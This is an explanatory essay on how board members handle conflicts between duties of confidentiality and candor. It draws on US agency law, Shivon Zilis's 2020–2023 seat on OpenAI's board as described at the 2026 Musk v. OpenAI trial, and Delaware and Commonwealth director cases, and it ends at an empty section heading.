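# What members of oversight bodies must disclose when they owe secrecy to someone else

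## How duties of secrecy and candor collide

Members of boards, advisory panels and tribunals usually also work for companies, advise clients or take research money, and in doing so they learn things they must keep secret. The body they serve expects them to disclose whatever bears on its decisions. These expectations usually don't conflict, but sometimes a member knows a fact that one party has a right to hear and another has a right to keep secret. Courts have long dealt with this problem in cases involving company directors, solicitors and estate agents. It has since arisen at AI companies, including OpenAI, where it concerned Shivon Zilis's seat on the board between 2020 and 2023.

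A duty of confidentiality is an obligation to keep information secret. A duty of candor is an obligation to tell the governing body one serves the facts that matter to its decisions or to its trust in the member. The governing body is the board, panel, tribunal or client owed this candor. A person has a conflict of duties when she cannot meet an obligation to one party without breaching an obligation to another.

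### Where the two duties come from

The most familiar source of a duty of confidentiality is a contract, such as the nondisclosure agreement a consultant signs. Directors and employees can also have a duty to keep the organisation's secrets because of their position, even if nobody wrote it down. Professional rules impose the duty on lawyers and doctors, and statutes impose it for particular kinds of information, such as tax records. A court may also find the duty in the circumstances alone, when someone received information knowing that the giver meant it to stay private. Lawyers say that a duty of this last kind arises in equity, the branch of judge-made law concerned with fair dealing.

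The source of a duty of secrecy affects who can lift it. A company can release its consultant with an email, but it cannot waive a secrecy statute that protects someone else. Some statutes instead void promises of secrecy. Leaving the job does not lift the duty. A law lesson from the online course provider Sophia explains that an agent who resigns still may not use the former principal's confidential information.

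The duty of candor has a similar range of sources. US federal law, for example, requires the finance chief of a listed company to tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud that involves management. The broadest source is the law of agency, which governs anyone (the agent) who agrees to act for another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Company officers are agents. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, a shareholder suit against the company's former head of human resources, Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) relied partly on that status to hold that officers must gather information in their own area and either deal with warning signs or report them upward. Officers have this duty because a board meets a few times a year and depends on them for nearly everything it knows. *Senior Corporate Officers' Duties* (2006) makes the same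 point in arguing that the chief executive and finance chief have a continuous duty to inform the board.

Agency law does not cover everyone who sits on or works for an oversight body. In *Disloyal Agents*, DeMott (2007) notes that a company's directors are not agents of its shareholders, because directors hold their management powers in their own right and do not take instructions. She also distinguishes agents, who represent the principal in dealings with others, from people who simply provide a service, such as architects and garage mechanics. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI lab's models or reviews its safety practices, may well be a service provider in this sense. Its duty of candor would then depend mostly on its contract. The agency rules are a starting point for reasoning about directors and evaluators, but may not bind them directly.

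### Conflicts of duties and conflicts of interest

Most organisations have a policy on conflicts of interest, but conflicts of duties differ in what the person can do about them. DeMott retells a story from the memoir of Warren Seavey, a law professor who bought a house in Nebraska in 1926. Without knowing it, he offered $500 more than the lowest price the owner had told her agent she would take. The agent accepted the offer and kept the $500. He had a conflict of interest, which he could easily have resolved by telling the owner and handing over the money, at nobody's expense but his own.

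A conflict of duties cannot be resolved that way. If a lawyer learns from one client something that another client badly needs to know, telling the second client injures the first, who has done nothing to deserve it. A rule to "disclose everything relevant" works well enough against self-dealing, but here it would require one breach to prevent another. In practice, the two kinds of conflict often occur together. DeMott's main example is *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood*, decided by the House of Lords in 2005, in which a law firm owed irreconcilable duties to the buyer and the seller of the same site. The firm had also lent the buyer his deposit, so it had a financial reason of its own to stay silent. When a member says "I was under a duty of confidentiality", the governing body therefore has good reason to ask whether the member also stood to gain from saying nothing.

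### Four levels of disclosure

Disclosure comes in degrees. Suppose that a hospital trustee also advises a maker of scanners, and knows in confidence that the maker will soon withdraw the model the hospital is about to buy. She could tell her fellow trustees any of the following, in rising order of detail:

1. She owes someone secrecy.
2. The secret concerns medical equipment.
3. She owes it to the scanner maker.
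4. The maker is about to withdraw the model.

Limited disclosure means stopping short of the secret itself while telling the governing body enough to judge the conflict.

The first three statements give the trustees most of what they need to protect the hospital. Once they know that their colleague has a confidential tie to the scanner maker, they can ask her to leave the room, take advice from someone else, or write to the maker and ask how long it will support the model. None of these steps requires them to learn what she knows. If she tells them nothing, they have no reason to take these steps, and they may well read her silence as a sign that she sees no problem with the purchase. This is why most disputes of this kind concern whether the member should have disclosed that a secret existed and whose it was. A governing body has a much weaker claim to the content of another party's secret,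 and seldom needs it.

Even limited disclosure can sometimes give the secret away. If the trustee's only client is the scanner maker, admitting that she holds a secret about equipment identifies the client, and identifying the client on the morning of the vote lets everyone guess the rest. A takeover bidder may want to keep secret even the fact that it has hired a lawyer. Limited disclosure works only when listeners don't already know enough to infer the secret from what the member reveals.

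### What a member can do

A member caught in a conflict of duties has five possible responses, and she can combine several of them.

A hospital trustee who owes secrecy to a scanner maker can disclose the secret to the hospital's governing body, which satisfies her duty of candor but breaches her duty of confidentiality unless some rule overrides it. She can also seek the scanner maker's consent, which the company may give expressly or a court may infer from a contract or trade practice. Only consent satisfies both duties in full, but to explain why she is asking for it, she may have to reveal the hospital's own secret that it is about to buy a scanner.

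She can make a limited disclosure, with the difficulty just described. She can also recuse herself, staying out of the discussion and the vote while remaining a member. Recusal keeps the secret from influencing the decision through her, but the other members still lack the information and may make the mistake she could have prevented. If the subject keeps coming up and she recuses herself every time, she can do little of her job.

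The member can instead withdraw, by declining the appointment or resigning from it. Under the Restatement discussed below, an agent can end her authority by telling the principal, regardless of any agreement between them. Withdrawal works best before the appointment begins. Resigning later stops the conflict from growing, but the governing body still does not know the secret fact, and the member is still not allowed to disclose it.

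### The general rule in US agency law

The usual statement of American agency law is the Restatement of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Institute's Restatements set out judge-made law as numbered rules. Courts often cite these rules, though they are not statutes. Three sections of the third Restatement of Agency bear on the problem, and the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the wording of two of them.

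Under section 8.05, an agent has a duty "not to use or communicate confidential information of the principal" for her own purposes or those of a third party. The hospital is a third party to the scanner maker, so telling the trustees would breach the duty even though the adviser gains nothing by it. The duty also covers use, and a member who keeps quiet but lets the secret influence her vote has arguably used it for the governing body's benefit. Voting in silence may therefore also be a breach, which favours recusal.

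Section 8.06(2) covers an agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them. She must deal fairly and in good faith with each and tell each that she acts for the other. She must also tell each principal every other fact that would reasonably affect its judgment, unless it has indicated that it already knows the fact or does not wish to know it. The rule always requires her to name the other party, and on its face it also requires her to disclose that party's secret if the secret matters to the deal. It has no exception for facts she holds in confidence for the other side, and an agent who cannot meet its terms should not act for both.

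The third rule, § 8.11, which Laster quotes in the McDonald's decision, applies far more widely because it does not depend on a shared transaction. An agent must use reasonable effort to give the principal facts that she knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would wish to have them or they are material to her duties. This duty applies only if she can provide the facts "without violating a superior duty owed by the agent to another person." The principal can also narrow it by indicating that it does not want certain information. Liability is narrower than the duty itself. Laster cites an earlier Delaware ruling, *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), under which an officer is liable for failing to pass on information only if the failure came from gross negligence or disloyalty.

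An agent's duty to disclose covers facts learned in private life. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of Bernard, who is buying land for an art collector named Isabella and knows that a third person holds an unrecorded claim on it. Bernard must tell Isabella about the claim, whether he learned of it in an earlier job or at a dinner party. Under American law, an agent may withhold a fact if he owes someone else a duty to keep it confidential, but not merely because he learned it privately.

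That excuse has a counterpart in the rules on imputation, under which the law treats what an agent knows as known to the principal. American courts generally impute whatever is material to the agent's work, wherever the agent learned it. DeMott explains that they make an exception for knowledge the agent must keep confidential for another person. Courts do not impute to a client what its lawyer learned from a different client, and in a North Carolina case the court did not impute to an employer what employees had told the company physician in confidence. The exception spares the principal from answering for facts that nobody was free to tell it, but the principal may still be harmed by making decisions without those facts.

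A principal's consent can release an agent from § 8.05 and the other duties of loyalty, but the conditions in § 8.06(1) are hard to meet when duties conflict. The agent must first disclose all the material facts to the principal whose consent she wants. Suppose the trustee asks the hospital to let her keep advising the scanner maker. The coming withdrawal of the model is plainly a material fact, and she cannot reveal it. However, the same clause lets a principal indicate that there are facts it does not wish to know. A governing body could agree, when it appoints someone, that it does not want to hear her other clients' secrets. Its consent cannot cover everything, since it must concern a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

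### What § 8.11 leaves unsettled

The text of § 8.11 does not explain what makes one duty superior to another. Its predecessor, § 381 of the second Restatement (1958), already had an exception for a "superior duty to a third person" but did not explain what made a duty superior either. The McDonald's decision does not answer the question, because the case concerned ignored complaints of sexual harassment and the court had no competing promise of secrecy to weigh.

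The decided examples suggest a generous reading of "superior" duty. Besides the lawyer and the company physician, DeMott cites *Kelly v Cooper*, a 1992 appeal from Bermuda in which the Privy Council held that an estate agent need not tell one client what he holds in confidence for another. An ordinary contract may be enough, since the Delaware Supreme Court's 1980 ruling in *Science Accessories v. Summagraphics*, as *Senior Corporate Officers' Duties* summarises it, does not require an agent to disclose information in breach of a confidential agreement. But if any confidentiality agreement will do, the word "superior" adds almost nothing, and an officer could excuse her silence by signing one after taking the job. The Restatement's wording does not support ranking duties to avoid this result, whether by source, with statutes and professional rules above private contracts, or by date, with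 secrecy duties the principal knew about at the start above those the agent took on later. Still, a promise the agent chose to make later may not excuse much, because she also owes general loyalty under § 8.01, and taking on a new obligation that stops her from serving the principal properly may itself breach that duty.

DeMott classes the duty to inform as a duty of performance and the ban on revealing confidences as a duty of loyalty. A breach of loyalty exposes the agent to a wider and harsher set of remedies, so an agent who is unsure which duty is superior will often find it safer to say nothing.

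Section 8.11 also leaves open whether the agent must tell the principal that she is holding something back. A fair reading suggests that she usually must, because the exception covers only facts that she cannot provide without violating the other duty. Most principals would want to know that she owes secrecy to someone, and she can often tell them so without revealing anything protected. If Bernard's earlier client had sworn him to secrecy about the claim on the land, he could still have told Isabella that he was not free to tell her everything he knew about the property. She could then have demanded a written warranty from the seller or hired someone else.

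The contrary reading also has some merit. The section requires only reasonable effort to provide facts, and it does not mention warnings or partial answers. Some confidentiality agreements forbid the signer to reveal that the agreement exists, so even a bare warning would breach them. A warning can also do more harm than its content justifies. Isabella, for example, might drop a sound purchase because of a hint that Bernard could not explain. If even a hint would breach the duty, the agent's remaining options under § 8.11 are to recuse herself or withdraw, and either may prompt the question she cannot answer.

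## Shivon Zilis on OpenAI's board, 2020 to 2023

Shivon Zilis faced this kind of conflict while she sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By 2021 she owed confidentiality to Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder who left its board in 2018 and started a rival company in 2023. Most public knowledge of the conflict comes from testimony in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and two of his co-founders, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk alleged that they had betrayed a charity's mission for profit. The main witnesses all had a stake in the outcome. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, had joined the suit as a plaintiff but later dropped her claims.

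### Working for Musk while advising OpenAI

Zilis became an adviser to OpenAI in 2016, after working in venture capital. According to the news site Local News Matters, Brockman had offered her the job of chief operating officer, but OpenAI had no products yet, and she preferred to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk there and began working for him in 2017. In *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, Lopatto quotes her describing that job as covering his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI".

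In August and September 2017 the founders argued about how to pay for the computing power they needed. Zilis carried messages between Musk and the other three, Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but did not pass on everything. All three knew that she worked for Musk and found her useful for that reason. Lopatto, whose column is openly hostile to her, describes an email of August 20, 2017, in which Zilis wrote that Musk's quarterly payment of $5 million was on hold and that OpenAI would probably soon realise it. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the hold on September 1. Zilis also wrote to a colleague that she had not told the OpenAI team about Musk's idea to put her and two of his other aides on the board, which would have given him control. She was then Musk's employee and only an informal adviser to OpenAI, so she may have been right to keep his plans to herself.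 Still, the emails are the clearest evidence that she would keep a secret of Musk's from OpenAI when their interests diverged.

Musk left the board in February 2018. Zilis then texted him to ask whether she should "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself, and added that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. He chose "close and friendly", and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. She explained at trial that the founders were going through a "weird half breakup" in which Musk was still donating, and that she wanted to know whether he still wished to be involved, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Lopatto notes that Zilis had not remembered this context at her deposition, the sworn interview before the trial. She sent the text about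 two years before she joined the board, so it cannot show what she did as a director, but anyone considering her for the board would have wanted to see it.

### The board seat and the confidentiality agreement

Altman invited Zilis to join the board in 2020. Her professional tie to Musk and her opinion of him were both openly known. In a public reply to one of his critics, which Fortune (2022) quotes, she wrote that "there's no one I respect and admire more".

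In late 2020, Musk offered to father children for Zilis as a donor, according to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*. Zilis testified that she wanted to be a mother, that health problems had made a conventional relationship difficult, and that she and Musk had had only a "one-off" romantic encounter years before. She accepted Musk's offer and gave birth to twins in 2021 after in vitro fertilisation. She had signed an agreement to keep his paternity confidential. The agreement also provided that he would not be heavily involved in the children's lives, according to NDTV's *Offered to be platonic sperm donor*, which draws on a BBC report.

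IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Mole' or Mother of Four* recounts that Zilis gave the agreement as her reason for not telling Altman who the father was. She also testified that she wanted to spare the children the security risks of a public connection to Musk. She kept the secret from everyone, including her own father, which supports her account. There is no sign that she devised it to mislead OpenAI.

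### Disclosure in July 2022 and the decision to keep her

In July 2022 a reporter from Business Insider phoned Zilis to say that the outlet had obtained court documents naming Musk as the father and was about to publish. She called her own father first, then Altman. Brockman testified that he learned of it from the news.

The board then considered whether she should stay. Some members wanted her removed, according to Brockman, but he and Altman voted to keep her. Brockman testified that Zilis told him she had conceived by IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic", Luciano-Adams reports. He had been her friend for about a decade, and he told the court, "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control." Press accounts of the trial mention no conditions on her staying, such as recusal from matters involving Musk.

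Lopatto's description of the board as "incredibly naive" seems too harsh, since the directors learned the central fact, discussed it and voted. But they appear to have relied on Zilis's description of the relationship, and two of those who voted to keep her were her friends. Calling the relationship "platonic" also addressed only whether she and Musk were a couple. Sharing children gave them a lasting tie either way, and that tie could matter as much as a romance if Musk's interests conflicted with OpenAI's.

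### The Microsoft vote and her departure

Zilis voted to approve OpenAI's multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023. Musk condemned the second, a $10 billion investment, as the point when the other founders "stole the charity". Her vote for it is evidence that she did not simply follow his wishes. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while a director, and that her relationship with him did not affect her conduct. When counsel asked whether her job on the board included funnelling information to him, she answered, "Certainly not." *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that, when asked about divided loyalties, she said she had "an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity".

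OpenAI's lawyers, by contrast, argued that Zilis kept Musk informed of the company's decisions after he left, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But the message that most directly supports this, the text about keeping information flowing, dates from 2018, before she joined the board. The vote for the Microsoft deal doesn't settle the matter either, because a director can vote against someone's wishes and still tell him about the vote. OpenAI's leaders themselves kept using her as a channel to Musk. As late as 2023, Altman asked her whether he should post something nice about Musk.

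By February 2023 Altman had heard that Musk was planning an AI company. Zilis said at her deposition that Altman called her about it and that she replied, "Well if that's true, this is the time to resign." By the time of the trial she no longer remembered the call. In February 2023 she texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known". She added that "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and recruits from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". She left the board in March.

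OpenAI alleged that Zilis had known of Musk's plans before they were public. The phrase "has become well known" gives that some support, since it suggests she had heard of the effort when few others had. Her reported answer to Altman, which began "if that's true", suggests she had not known. Lopatto does not believe that Musk, who was seeing the children every week, never mentioned the company to her. That suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on what couples usually talk about, and no quoted message shows when Zilis found out.

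### How the trial ended

The court never resolved these disputes. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations had run out. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) adds that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and that the judge then dismissed the case.

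OpenAI's claim that Zilis kept Musk informed was relevant to this ground because a claimant who learns of a grievance early has less excuse for suing late. But the jury could have reached its verdict without believing the claim, since OpenAI also had documents showing that Musk knew about its for-profit subsidiary and had considered investing in it. The verdict also did not decide whether Zilis breached a duty of candor to her fellow directors, a question Musk's suit did not raise. Delaware courts have built up a body of law on candor between directors.

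### What the board needed to know about her tie to Musk

Zilis did not tell the board about her personal tie to Musk or the agreement to keep it secret. If OpenAI was right, she also withheld his plan for a competitor. The board's claim to be told was different for each of these facts.

The directors already knew that she worked for Musk. From 2021 they also needed to know that she had a close and lasting personal tie to him, because shared parenthood, unlike a job, is permanent. Knowing this, they could have kept her out of discussions about Musk or the staff he was trying to hire. They did not need to know about the IVF, the terms of the donation or the children.

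Of the four levels of disclosure, the board needed the second and third: what kind of matter the secret covered, and to whom she owed it. A member can usually disclose that much without revealing the secret itself, but Zilis probably could not. She had recently had twins and had not named their father. If she had told her colleagues that she had a private tie to Elon Musk that she could not describe, they would have guessed that he was the father.

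Zilis could have asked Musk for consent to tell one person, such as an outside lawyer advising the board. Her request would have revealed nothing to him, unlike the hospital trustee's request to the scanner maker, because Musk already knew she was on the board. None of the reported testimony indicates that she asked. She could also have recused herself from everything involving Musk and truthfully given her job with him as the reason. That would have protected the board from much of the risk without her mentioning the children.

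The privacy of the matter only partly changes what Zilis owed the board. It gave her a strong reason to withhold the paternity itself, especially since the children had no say and would bear the risks of publicity, but a weaker reason to give the board no warning at all. Conflict rules are meant to cover family ties, among other things, and a person with such a tie is badly placed to judge how much it matters. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, said of Zilis that when a director is unsure whether she has a conflict, "it's not up to you as the individual to decide".

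In Zilis's defence, her tie to Musk may have seemed slight at first. The agreement treated him as a donor who would play little part in the children's lives, and many people would not think of a donor as family. She testified that his role then grew into that of a father. A director's duty of candor continues as circumstances change, so a director who reasonably said nothing in early 2021 could have had something to disclose a year later.

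### The existence of the agreement

The agreement was a separate fact that Zilis could have disclosed without saying what it covered. As witnesses described it, it protected Musk's paternity, so a bare statement that she had signed a confidentiality agreement with him might not have breached it. (The full text is not public, so it may also have barred her from mentioning it.)

But such a statement would have been of little use to the board. Technology companies routinely require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, so the directors would have assumed that someone who worked at Tesla and Neuralink owed Musk secrecy. Unlike the hospital's trustees, they already knew who was owed secrecy, but they didn't know that the agreement was personal. More detailed levels of disclosure are usually more useful to a board, but the usefulness of each depends on what the board already knows.

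The timing of the agreement weakens it as an excuse. Musk made his offer towards the end of 2020, the year Zilis joined the board, so she probably signed when she was already a director or about to become one. She accepted a duty of secrecy that was likely to conflict with a duty of candor she already had or could foresee. Such a promise may excuse less than one made before the duty of candor was in view, as the discussion of § 8.11 suggested. But she was making a decision about having children, and few people would expect her to clear that with a board.

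### Knowledge of the competing venture

If Zilis learned of Musk's plans only when Altman called, she had nothing to disclose before then, and by resigning within weeks she did what the board could reasonably expect.

If she instead knew earlier, as OpenAI alleged, the board's need for protection would have been at its most urgent, and her family's privacy would not have justified her silence. A rival's plan to hire OpenAI's researchers is a business matter, and the paternity agreement, as witnesses described it, did not cover it. Hearing the news at home would not have excused her either, because an agent's duty to disclose covers facts learned in private life, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a director.

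She might still have owed Musk secrecy about the plan, because she worked for his companies. OpenAI had no right to a competitor's plans as such, but it was entitled to directors who did not read its board papers while knowing that someone so close to them was about to compete with it. Limited disclosure would have failed, because telling the board that she held a secret of Musk's about a new AI business would have revealed the secret. Recusal would not have worked either, because a rival AI lab bears on almost everything OpenAI's board discusses, including the Microsoft investment. Her remaining option was to resign as soon as she knew, saying only that she had a conflict. The other directors might have guessed the reason, but she would not have told them, and she would have stopped receiving OpenAI's plans.

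### The Helion proposal

The board handled a different conflict more formally while Zilis was a member. OpenAI was considering a large energy agreement with Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, and Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in it. According to Local News Matters, the board knew of their interests and neither man voted. GeekWire reports that Altman confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, and said that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with the company.

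Altman and Brockman had a conflict of interest, but they could reveal their shareholdings without breaking a promise to anyone. Zilis would have had to expose other people's secrets along with her own, so it would be unfair to conclude that she should simply have done the same. It is more useful to compare what the board did once it knew. The interested directors stayed out of the vote on Helion. After July 2022 the board also knew about Zilis's tie to Musk, and the solution Brockman described was to trust her.

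Even on Helion, disclosure and recusal did not satisfy everyone. Zilis called the proposal a "major bet on a speculative technology" and testified that the discussions lacked candor and substance, though Brockman described the deal as a non-binding roadmap for later agreements. The other directors still needed facts to judge the deal, above all about Helion's technical progress. Altman may have been unable to supply them, because as a member of Helion's board he would normally have owed it secrecy about that progress. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports that he left that board in March 2026 as the two companies discussed a partnership, and that he said he would stay out of the negotiations because he still had a financial interest. Leaving the board would not have freed him to share what he had learned in confidence.

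It is unclear what OpenAI's written rules required of its directors in either case. Ebrahim said he could not tell whether the company had clear policies for board members at the time. Many conflict policies focus on financial interests, which would have covered the Helion shares but perhaps not an unpaid family tie or a promise of secrecy. If OpenAI had such a policy, Zilis could have complied with it without telling the board a fact that some members considered grounds for removing her once they learned it.

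## Company directors with duties to two companies

A director can owe loyalty and secrecy to two organisations at once, and company law has dealt with such directors for more than a century. For example, a parent company often puts its own executives on a subsidiary's board, and a large shareholder or lender may choose a director to watch over its money.

A director who serves two companies must nearly always disclose her own conflict, though countries differ on the reason. Whether she must also pass on what she learned in confidence at the other company is a separate question, and courts have rarely required it. The best-known American case involved both questions.

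### Weinberger v. UOP

In 1975 the Signal Companies, a technology group with cash to invest, bought 50.5% of UOP, an industrial company, at $21 a share. Signal chose six of UOP's thirteen directors, five of whom were Signal directors or employees. By 1978 Signal had found no better use for its remaining cash and considered buying the other 49.5%.

Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, used UOP's data to study the idea. They concluded that the purchase would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24 a share. Signal would earn a return of 15.7% if it paid $21 and 15.5% at $24. The extra $3 a share would have made little difference to Signal, but it was worth more than $17 million to UOP's other shareholders.

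Signal offered $21 a share when UOP's shares were trading at $14.50. Signal's directors had the study, but nobody showed it to UOP's outside directors, who approved the offer within four business days. Signal's people on the UOP board took part in the meeting but abstained from the vote, although according to the minutes they would have voted yes. Holders of just over half the minority shares then voted for the deal without knowing about the $24 figure.

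In *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the defendants had not shown the deal to be fair. It reasoned that the directors Signal had chosen still owed UOP undivided loyalty, and that a person who sits on two boards owes "the same duty of good management to both corporations." Directors on both sides of a transaction must therefore prove that both the process and the price were entirely fair. Signal's directors could not, because UOP's outside directors lacked material information that two of their fellow directors had produced. The shareholders had also lacked this information when they voted, so their approval did not help Signal. The court added that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for such divided loyalties.

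The decision does not clearly establish a general rule that a director must give one company's secrets to the other. The court gave no weight to Signal's interest in hiding its top price, which is among the most sensitive things a buyer knows, but Signal had a weak claim to secrecy. Its officers had built the study from UOP's information, and as majority shareholder Signal owed fairness to the people it was buying out. An unconnected bidder would owe UOP no such duty.

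The court said that directors in Arledge and Chitiea's position must act for the good of both companies unless they abstain totally or the companies set up an independent negotiating structure. Sitting through the meeting without voting was not enough. The two men could probably have kept Signal's top price to themselves if they had stayed out of UOP's side of the deal and had not used its data.

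### City of Fort Myers v. Haley

No one relied on a competing duty of secrecy in John Haley's case, so it concerns only the first question. Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consultancy that agreed in 2015 to merge with the insurance broker Willis. Towers was the stronger company, yet its shareholders were to receive 49.9% of the merged business and a dividend of $4.87 a share. This package was worth 9% less than Towers shares had been trading for. Haley led the negotiations, and his board knew that he would run the merged company and could expect a raise.

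That September, ValueAct, an investment fund that owned about a tenth of Willis, showed Haley a proposal for his future pay. His long-term share awards for his last three years at Towers could have brought him at most about $24 million. ValueAct's plan could bring him more than $140 million over his first three years at the merged company. The fund's chief investment officer, Jeffrey Ubben, sat on the Willis board and was likely to join the merged company's board.

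Towers shareholders seemed ready to reject the merger, so Haley and Ubben agreed to raise the dividend to $10. Shareholders who later sued alleged that this was the lowest dividend that would win the vote, and that Haley settled for it to secure the pay Ubben had promised him. They also alleged that he did not tell the board about the pay proposal before it approved the new terms.

A lower court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the directors already knew Haley would earn more and that ValueAct's document was only a proposal. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the suit. Both sides agreed that the plaintiffs had to show three things: that the director had a material interest of his own in the deal, that he failed to disclose it to the board, and that a reasonable board member would have considered it significant in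 evaluating the deal. To decide whether an interest is material, a court asks whether it affected or would probably affect that particular director.

Information is material to a board if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making a careful decision. Delaware uses a different test for shareholders, under which a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. The court thought the pay proposal, as alleged, met both tests. ValueAct could not bind the merged company, but the prospect of the money could still affect how hard Haley bargained. The chair of Towers's compensation committee had also testified that he would have wanted to know about the discussions.

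Justice Vaughn accepted the majority's statement of the law but dissented on the facts. In his view, the board had understood the conflict from the start, since one of its members had proposed Haley as chief executive of the merged company and the board had still let him negotiate. Haley had merely thanked Ubben for the presentation, and the complaint did not allege that the two discussed Haley's pay afterward. Vaughn also found the committee chair's answer ambiguous, because "discussing his compensation" might not cover listening to someone else's proposal.

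The dissent shows how hard it can be to say when further detail about a known conflict becomes material. But the majority has the better argument about a possible fivefold increase in pay. A board might send someone with its negotiator if it knows he could earn an extra $100 million, but may let him negotiate alone if it expects him to get an ordinary raise. OpenAI's directors similarly knew that Shivon Zilis worked for Musk, but not that she had become much closer to him.

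The case had not reached trial, so the court made no finding that Haley had put his own interests first. The court said that a board may let a conflicted chief executive negotiate, provided he discloses the conflict and the board manages it. In *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations*, Halper, Stanisci and Bieger advise directors to keep the board informed as a conflict deepens, even if the board already knows its outline.

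### Nominee directors

A nominee director is on the board because a particular shareholder, lender or group nominated her, and it expects her to look after its interests. Most disputes about nominees concern information that the company wants to keep from the nominator. These disputes are also relevant to whether a director must tell the company her nominator's secrets, because the same rules determine how much a company can expect from a person with two loyalties.

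Austin (1995), in *Representatives and Fiduciary Responsibilities*, contrasts the strict language of English judges with the more accommodating decisions in Australia and New Zealand. His main English example is *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer*. The society had put three of its nominees on the five-member board of a subsidiary that made rayon. It then moved the subsidiary's business into one of the society's own departments, and the three nominees did nothing to stop it. Lord Denning said the conflict had put them in "an impossible position", but still held that they were wrong to put the society first. They had to defend the subsidiary while they remained on its board. He did not say that they had to disclose everything they knew about the society's plans.

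Three cases from Australia and New Zealand concerned boards that tried to keep information from a member:

- In *Bennetts v Board of Fire Commissioners* (1967), a fire board in New South Wales was deciding whether to appeal against an industrial ruling in a dispute with the firefighters' union. It asked the member whom the union had elected to promise not to show the union its lawyer's advice. He refused. Street J held that a board member must serve the board's public purpose and is not a "listening post" for the group that elected him.
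- In *Berlei Hestia v Fernyhough* (1980), an Australian company owned 40% of a New Zealand company and appointed three of its directors. The two companies had begun to compete in Australia, so the New Zealand directors tried to shut the other three out of management. The court stopped them.
- In *Molomby v Whitehead* (1985), the staff-elected director of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation asked for documents about legal fees. The managing director called them confidential, but the court held that Molomby was entitled to see them because he had no clear conflict.

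Austin reconciles the decisions by looking at what each director was likely to do with the information. Directors need information to do their job, so a board may withhold it only when they will clearly misuse it. Bennetts had practically said that he would, but nobody had shown that Molomby or the Australian directors would, even though the Australian directors represented a competitor. In another New Zealand case, *Trounce and Wakefield v NCF Kaiapoi* (1985), the judge would not let a company exclude two directors from its discussions of a takeover bid, although both also sat on the bidder's board.

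In these rulings, the courts assume that a director can learn one company's secrets and keep them from the other. A court that relies on her to keep those secrets can hardly also require her to tell the second company whatever would help it. This reasoning does not excuse her from disclosing that she has duties to both companies. In most of these cases everyone already knew that, because the company's constitution gave the nominator the right to appoint her.

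Austin finds the law surprisingly unclear on whether a nominee director may report to her nominator when no contract covers the point. Boardroom information is not automatically confidential, but the circumstances in which the director received it or the board's usual practice may make it so. Even when the information is not confidential, she may not use it against the company. The purpose of the appointment also matters. Equal partners in a joint venture probably expect their nominees to report back freely, but a company that invites a minority shareholder to suggest a director probably does not.

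Australian lawyers usually cite *Harkness v Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, a 1993 New South Wales decision, for the stricter view that directors must keep their board's deliberations confidential, even from the organisation that nominated them, unless the company agrees otherwise.

Shareholders can also agree to change a nominee's duties. In *Levin v Clark*, another New South Wales case, the seller of a majority stake in a company had lent the buyer the purchase money. Two directors linked to the seller stayed on the board, with special powers to use if the buyer defaulted. When he did, they acted mainly in the seller's interest. Jacobs J allowed this because the shareholders had agreed to narrow the directors' duty. Austin doubts that such an agreement would protect directors who set out to destroy the company's business, as the society's nominees had helped to do in the Scottish case.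 He advises companies and nominators to agree, when a director is appointed, on what information the director may pass on.

Shell had left this unsettled when it bid for Austen & Butta, a company on whose board it had nominees. Australian law required a bidder to publish any information it had that would matter to the target's shareholders. Shell's offer document included facts that its nominees had learned as directors, and Austen & Butta got an injunction to stop Shell from serving the document. In 1992 the judge left the injunction in place, mainly because Shell had consented to it. He suggested that a bidder in this position might be unable to make an offer, since it could neither publish the confidential information nor lawfully leave it out.

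### When a shared director's knowledge is imputed

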